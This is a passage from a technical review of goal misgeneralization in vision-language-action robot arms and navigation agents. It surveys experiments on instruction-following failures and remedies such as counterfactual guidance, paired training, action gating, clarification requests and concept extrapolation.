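Fang and colleagues conclude that vision overrides language, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that language selects a stored routine. Either account could explain why an arm returns to an object's old place. Suppose an arm has practised taking soup from the left in one scene and butter from the right in another. Someone then asks for the butter in the soup scene, where the butter is at the back. The arm will reach to the left if the scene determines its movement, to the right if the instruction triggers a stored routine, and to the back if it finds the butter.

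In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training. So each account is right about some models. Even π0.5 may fall back on the scene when an instruction is unlike any it was trained on, which would help explain why it completed the scene's usual task so often in LIBERO-CF.

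The same model can also behave differently after different training. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, π0.5 attempted the task associated with the view instead of the instructed task in every run. SmolVLA never did, although it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. This is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for the two models. Whether the arm follows the instruction seems to depend on both the network and which cues were reliable in the training data.

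Zhang and colleagues asked whether an arm that reaches for an object's old position has failed to find the object. A network's attention weights measure how much each word draws on each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the weights for its name shifted to the new position in π0.5 but not in π0. Yet π0.5 reached for the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs of the position test.

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the movement part by two routes. It can change how the network processes the image, which the movement part then reads, or the movement part can read the words directly. On a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The network had located the object, and this guided the arm, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the object's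 old place. In the original scenes, both routes led to the same spot, so blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

This isn't true of every object. The attention weights for "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for that bottle, so π0.5 may not know which one it is. An observer would see the arm go to the old place in both cases.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

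Most of the failed probes look like goal misgeneralization, because the arm smoothly carries out a task that nobody requested. Each demonstration showed the right movement for its instruction, so the training signal was correct, as it was with the coin in CoinRun.

The label also requires that the arm could have done the requested task, and this varies. When Fang and colleagues removed the practised object in one suite, π0.5's failure rate fell from 76% to 46%, so roughly two fifths of its original failures were probably on tasks it could do. The rest may be capability failures, as may many failures with objects that the arm had never handled or could not name.

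It is also debatable whether such an arm has a goal. A stored movement with small corrections looks rather like what Langosco and colleagues call a "device", which has no goal. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 reached every object that they had moved by less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm. The goal "pick up whatever is near the usual place" describes much of this behaviour. That goal is wrong, and the arm pursues it with real but limited skill, so the term "goal misgeneralization" fits these arms less neatly than it fits the agents in the maze.

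### Amplifying the instruction

If the words have too little influence, one remedy is to increase it while the arm is working. In counterfactual action guidance, Fang and colleagues calculate one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{with}}$, and another without it, $a_{\text{without}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

With $\omega=1$, this is the ordinary movement. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 8 cm to the right. With $\omega=1.5$, the arm moves $-10+1.5\times 8=2$ cm to the right, and with $\omega=3$ it moves 14 cm to the right. Too high a value makes the movements inaccurate, so the researchers used 1.5 for π0.5.

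On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8% with no further training. The rate reached 21.7% when a separately trained model without language supplied $a_{\text{without}}$, and the arm then completed the practised task in 36% of runs instead of 61%. On a real arm, guidance raised success by an average of 17 percentage points. Guidance cannot give the arm a skill it lacks, and most requests in simulation still failed.

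Guidance can also reduce accuracy when the instruction itself causes the error. Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0.5 after moving the alphabet soup, and the arm reached the soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. Guidance had strengthened the link the model had learned between the instruction and that location.

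They therefore adjusted the two routes separately. If $v$ is the network's prediction at one step, $v_g$ the part of it due to the route through the image, and $v_d$ the part due to the direct route, they used

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d.$$

This raised success on moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Because the model was not retrained or told where the objects were, the improvement is further evidence that π0.5 already had the skill for many of the tasks it failed.

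### One instruction, two scenes

The other remedy changes the training. If an instruction always comes with the same movement, the arm can look up the movement, so Chen and colleagues added scenes in which the same instruction calls for a different one. Each training example is then a pair. The instruction $\ell$ goes with movement $a$ in scene $s$ and with movement $a'$ in scene $s'$, and the network learns from both at once:

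$$L=L(s,\ell,a)+L(s',\ell,a')$$

In simulation, the researchers made the second scene by mirroring the first or shifting its objects. They also mirrored the movement, replayed it, and kept it only if the task succeeded. Mirroring Object scenes from front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The arm could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and it couldn't easily see which movement the scene required. In one trial, success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Someone training a robot on "find the exit" would likewise need buildings where the exit is in different places and the robot can see the difference.

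For a test on a real arm, they used four objects and one instruction, "pick up the [object] and put it in the box". Every model learned from 400 demonstrations. One had 100 per object in a single layout, and the others had 25 per object in each of four layouts:

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Objects and box in unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
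| Unseen object in an unseen position | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

Success at unseen positions rose from 8% to 88%, mostly because of the varied layouts. The pairing added more in the swap test. It can also help with existing data. On CALVIN, a benchmark whose demonstrations already contain the same instructions in different scenes, pairing alone raised the share of runs that completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%.

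Paired training teaches the arm only the distinctions that the pairs require. After this training in simulation, π0.5 still went to the old destination in 3 of 30 runs when the instruction named a new one, compared with 29 of 30 for the original model. But when the researchers changed the object's name in the Spatial suite's instructions, the arm still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that suite had mentioned the bowl, so the arm had never needed to respond to that word.

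Even a few demonstrations of the neglected tasks may help, as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene. On four other tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task and 22 with two. Adding guidance raised these counts to 8, 20 and 30.

Other researchers have tried to make models rely less on the scene. Gerigk and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the task from the image features alone, and trained the vision part of the network to make the classifier fail. On a real robot, one SmolVLA variant had always followed the colour of a cup and the background instead of the instruction. With this method, it followed the instruction in every trial where the instruction conflicted with those cues. The method needs a label for each task, and the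 tests involved only two tasks at a time. For π0.5, it failed in one of three training runs in simulation. Xu and colleagues first train the movement part of their model without any words, so that it has learned to produce movements before language is introduced. In a pick-and-place test with unseen objects, their model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 70% for π0.5.

### Unfamiliar objects and newer models

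A robot arm keeps some of its ability to handle unfamiliar objects after fine-tuning. In real-arm tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with a cube and 6 of 10 with a basketball, neither of which was in its fine-tuning data. In four of the five failures with the cube, it carried out the practised task instead.

Broader tests give lower success rates. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 VLAs on a new set of simulated tasks. They averaged 32.9% success on tasks similar to the training data and 7.2% on tasks that departed from it. SimpleVLA-RL, which had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall. Nine of the twelve models scored zero on unfamiliar combinations of abilities. But when Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on data aimed at its weaknesses, its score on held-out scenarios rose by 72 points.

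The largest developers have since released newer models. In April, Physical Intelligence presented a successor to π0.5, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls "steerable". According to Gerigk and colleagues, it combines broader data with changes to the model and its training to improve generalization. Google DeepMind announced a model with whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork in July (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*), and a version with better dexterity, reliability and safety in November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

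None of the diagnoses above covers these models. Their broader abilities may well make them better at following new instructions, but a dexterous and reliable arm can still pick up the butter every time someone asks for the soup. Broad training before fine-tuning did not prevent this kind of failure in π0.5, so the swap test would be most informative after a customer has fine-tuned a new model on one kitchen where every cup was in its usual place.

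## Can an agent tell that a goal does not fit the scene?

In most of the tests so far, the requested object was present and the robot only had to choose it. Outside a test, someone may ask for the soup after a flatmate has eaten it, or for "the exit" on a floor that has three. A request can fail to fit a scene in at least three ways, and a careful assistant would respond differently to each.

Sometimes nothing in the scene fits the concept. An assistant sent to the kitchen for a cup would look in the cupboards and the dishwasher, then report that there are no cups and perhaps offer a glass. Sometimes several things fit. "A cup" usually means any of them will do, but "the exit" suggests that the speaker has one in mind, so it is worth asking which one if the exits lead to different places. Sometimes the best candidate only arguably fits, such as a ground-floor window when someone wants an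 exit. The assistant could describe the window and let the speaker decide. People disagree about such cases and change their minds, so better eyesight would not help.

### Searching for something that is not there

In a study cited by *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts. To test how robots cope with such mistakes, Su, Wang and colleagues took instructions that send an agent to an object in a particular room, and had a language model replace the object with a plausible one that the room lacked. A detector checked every photograph of the room for the new object. People audited 5% of the results and found errors in fewer than 2% of those.

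The test uses 718 pairs of instructions in ten unfamiliar buildings. Each pair has an original instruction and an altered one, so the object is missing exactly half the time. An agent can move, stop at the object, or answer "not found".

A simple count of right answers would reward an agent that says "not found" at the door and happens to be correct. Su and colleagues therefore also score the search. For each run $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the agent reached the right room and $c_i$ be 1 if its answer was correct, and otherwise 0. Let $v_i$ be the share of the room's labelled objects that came into view, $p_i$ the distance the agent covered in the room, and $\ell_i$ the length of a reference search. The score, called REV-SPL, is then

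$$\text{REV-SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,c_i\,v_i\,\min\left(\frac{p_i}{\ell_i},\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right).$$

Suppose the reference search is 10 m long. An agent that correctly answers "not found" after 10 m, having seen 90% of the objects, scores 0.9. One that gives the same answer after 2 m, having seen half of them, scores $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. One that answers after 20 m, having seen 90%, scores 0.45.

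| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, trained on example routes | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

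Agents were right more often than the best score of 6.1% suggests. With GPT-3.5, ROAM, which Su and colleagues designed, reached the room and answered correctly in 37.6% of runs. That is still only 64% of the runs in which it reached the room, and always giving the same answer would have been right in about half.

The score may also be too strict. If it is calculated the same way for both kinds of request, as the formula suggests, an agent that sees the object as it enters the room and stops immediately scores close to zero. All the language models in the table are at least two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what GPT-6 would do.

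Adding a "not found" option to an agent like DUET leads it to give up early. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the example routes don't mark when a search is complete, so an agent that imitates them does not reliably learn when to stop. ObjectNav agents have similar trouble, but when they stop too early, the robot is at least left beside the wrong object, where a person can see the mistake.

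In ROAM, a trained navigator finds the room, and then a language model directs the search with the help of a detector. ROAM may answer "not found" only when it meets a stopping rule, such as having run out of places to look. In 55.7% of the cases where it gave that answer but the object was there, it had failed to reach the room. A person who hears "there is no plant in the study" would assume that the robot had been in the study. If the robot also reported where it had looked, this kind of error would be much easier to catch.

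### Robot arms that always start

A robot arm running a VLA usually can't answer "not found", but it could stay still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six fine-tuned models do this. They gave each model an empty instruction from 200 starting positions in the LIBERO Goal scene, which allows ten tasks. They counted an arm as staying still if it touched nothing, completed no task and moved less than 5 cm.

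All six models started acting in every run. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, with π0.5 at the top of that range. SmolVLA rarely completed anything, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of the 200 runs. The models behaved much the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx", except that SmolVLA often moved without touching anything.

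The training explains this fairly well. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot is still. The models are therefore never trained on an example in which the right response is to wait.

Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T further instructions. When asked for a different task that was possible in the scene, the models did it in 92% and 96% of runs. When the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they still started every time, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. Naming an absent object made no difference either in the one version tested. These models evidently use an instruction to choose among the tasks they can do, but they do not decline when none of those tasks matches it.

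Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, which stopped none of the arms and cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second remedy was a gate outside the model. Before the arm moves, the gate asks the model for two plans from the same image, one with the instruction and one with an empty instruction. If $d$ is the distance between the plans, the arm may start only if

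$$d>\tau.$$

A model's plans vary a little even when the instruction stays the same, so the researchers measured that variation for each model and set $\tau$ above 95% of it. For one version of GR00T, $\tau$ was 1.18, well above the typical distance for "do something" (0.23) and well below that for a real task (2.67). The gate worked for five of the six models, holding the arm still in at least 96% of runs without a real task and wrongly blocking at most 5% of ordinary instructions.

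With π0.5, the gate let through 34% of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22% of ordinary instructions. One of the tasks it often blocked was the one π0.5 tends to do without an instruction. If someone asks for what the arm would have done anyway, the plans with and without the instruction are nearly the same, so the gate does not detect the request.

The third remedy was further training in which 15% of the samples had an empty or meaningless instruction and the correct response was to hold still. Across 1,800 runs with such instructions, the retrained models never completed a task, although two of the three often let the arm drift by 5 cm or more. But when the instruction named an absent object, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, about as often as before. They had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like a task, which is easier than checking whether the named object is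 present. The gate has the same limitation, since the words "pick up the soup" can change the plan even when there is no soup. All these runs took place in one simulated kitchen, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### What people leave unsaid

A robot that refused every incomplete instruction would be useless, because people leave things out all the time. For *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026), 50 people watched videos of 15 tasks and wrote how they would ask another person to do each one. Their instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with a single step and only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more.

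Xu and Wu counted three details for every step: the action, the object and the destination. In single-step tasks, people stated 89% of these details outright. In the longest tasks, they stated only 27% outright. Another 47% depended on the scene, like "the bin on the left", so an agent would have to look to work them out. The remaining 26% were missing, and the agent would have to guess them.

The researchers then varied the instructions for 120 simulated tasks. With every detail stated, π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time. The table shows what happened when they changed one aspect of the wording:

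| Instruction | Success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 38.0% | – |
| Objects and places described by how they look or where they are | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Desired result instead of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| An object or place left out | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Only the speaker's purpose | 22.8% | 15.2 |

The robot does well when it can find the missing detail by looking, but badly when it has to guess what the speaker wants. Two other models showed the same pattern. Some of the failures may have been sensible guesses. "Put the yellow mug away" doesn't say where, so a robot that chose a shelf would fail if the original task used a bin.

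A robot has to judge which omissions in a request matter. If it asked about everything people leave out, it would ask two or three questions after a 16-word request, some of them about things any person could have worked out.

### When to ask for help

One idea is for a robot to ask whenever it is unsure what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun, with an agent that had learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, acted as its mentor. In one version, the first agent asked for help when even its most probable action had a probability below a threshold $t$:

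$$\max_a \pi(a\mid s)<t$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The mentor then chose the action for that step. Four other measures of uncertainty worked about equally well.

Help improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked for it at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed since training. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to help. A detector for unusual images did better than the uncertainty measures, but no better than random asking.

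To see what a good rule for asking would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained one directly on the test levels. When the rule took the screen as input, the agent asked in 11.4% of the steps with a coin in view and never otherwise. When the rule took only the agent's internal features as input, the agent asked mostly near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Those features apparently held no record of the coin. Because a coin makes no difference to running right, meeting one does not make such an agent unsure, and it can be certain how to pursue its goal even when the goal is wrong.

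A robot built on a VLM has a better chance, because it can at least name the possible meanings. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues proposed KnowNo, in which a language model lists possible actions, including "something else", and gives each a probability. These probabilities can be too high or too low, so the designer first calibrates them on past requests with known answers. If more than one option remains plausible after calibration, the robot asks for help.

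Suppose the office robot has 99 past requests, and its designer wants the right answer to be among the plausible options at least 90% of the time. The designer looks up the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each case, puts these in order, and takes the tenth lowest as the cut-off. If new requests resemble the old ones, a new right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in that order. It therefore falls below the cut-off at most 10% of the time. Say the cut-off is 0.30, and the model gives these invented probabilities:

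| Meaning of "the exit" | "Find the exit" | "I smell smoke, find the exit" |
|---|---|---|
| Stairway | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Glass door | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Terrace door | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After the first request, the robot should ask, "The stairway or the glass door?" If it went to the stairway without asking, it would be wrong 56% of the time, assuming the probabilities are right. If a wrong trip wastes two minutes, guessing wastes $0.56\times120\approx67$ seconds on average, while asking takes ten seconds. After the second request, only the stairway is above 0.30, so the robot sets off.

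Two nearly equal scores are not always a reason to ask. If someone wants a cup and there are two clean ones on the table, the wrong choice hardly matters. The method also can't tell whether the speaker would have an answer if asked.

The 90% guarantee depends on new requests resembling the 99 used for calibration. If all 99 came from shops with one door, a model that relies on exit signs would have been right every time. In the office, it might give the stairway a confidence of 0.97 and go there without asking, even when the speaker meant the glass door.

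Recent models still ask for clarification or refuse too rarely. Jang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Doguhan Yeke and colleagues, robot planners accepted ambiguous requests and requests with false premises, but a warning in the prompt made planners built on VLMs decline more often. In the other, by Liyu Hou and colleagues, telling VLAs to check the premise had no consistent effect. This suggests that the part of the system that reasons in words should decide whether to proceed, before the arm receives an instruction.

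### Learning several concepts and choosing one

A robot could try to find out which concept the speaker has in mind instead of asking about each case. Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. Training can leave several concepts equally well supported, so Armstrong's approach is to learn more than one and then find out which one the speaker meant.

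*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents a test from Aligned AI, Armstrong's company. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD", so a program might learn to recognize either the expression or the word. The program also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or the reverse. It has to produce one classifier for each concept, and a person can then choose between them by labelling a single mixed picture. When 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mixed, Aligned AI's method classified 92.5% of cases correctly, while mostly random behaviour can reach 75%.

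Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain how a later version works. Two classifiers both learn to give the right answers on the labelled examples. The program then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. If $A$ is the set of $k$ examples where the first classifier leans most towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and $B$ is the reverse, the extra error to minimize is

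$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in A}\big[\ell_1(\text{no}\mid x)+\ell_2(\text{yes}\mid x)\big]+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in B}\big[\ell_1(\text{yes}\mid x)+\ell_2(\text{no}\mid x)\big],$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the classifiers' errors if the answer in brackets is taken as correct. On the remaining unlabelled examples, nothing pushes them apart.

For exits, the labelled examples might be the one-door shops, and the unlabelled examples might be photographs from many other buildings. One classifier could learn to respond to signs and the other to ways outside. The robot could then show someone the plain garden door and ask whether it counts as an exit. The answer would also apply to every later door on which the two classifiers disagree.

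The designer has to choose $k$ by guessing how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues found that a version that assumed disagreement on at least half the examples did badly when the real share was lower. The earlier method *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, also learns several classifiers and uses a few labels to select one, but it works best when the two features are unrelated in the unlabelled data.

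In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the agent that runs past its coin. The agent explored, without reward, 50 levels with coins in new places and formed two hypotheses about what had earned points in training. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person saw a picture of success under each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward.

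| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the one a person picked | 71.7% |

A single answer therefore raised success by 12.6 points over ordinary training. In one level, the agent that received the answer went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. Even with the answer, the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the scores don't show whether it was aiming at something else or lacked the skill to reach it. The agent that pursued both hypotheses needed no answer. A robot could similarly look for a door that is an exit on every plausible reading, and ask only if there isn't one.

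The main objection is that a person can pick the right concept only if it is among the candidates. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both are always 0 or both are always 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of any digit would also distinguish the pictures. The unlabelled pictures the program sees determine which of these features it separates. Armstrong also accepts that the approach fails when there are too many options and a bad choice would be too harmful.

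*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) supports this worry, reporting that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may disagree about unrelated features. If none of the unlabelled buildings had a roof terrace, the robot might offer a choice between "has a sign" and "leads outside". Someone who wanted to reach the street would pick the second, and the robot could then take them to the terrace.

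More candidate concepts would help, but the robot would have to ask more questions. One yes-or-no answer can separate two concepts, and the four readings of "exit" in the office need two answers. But the same person may mean something different by the word on another day, so a concept the robot chose last week could be wrong for today's request.
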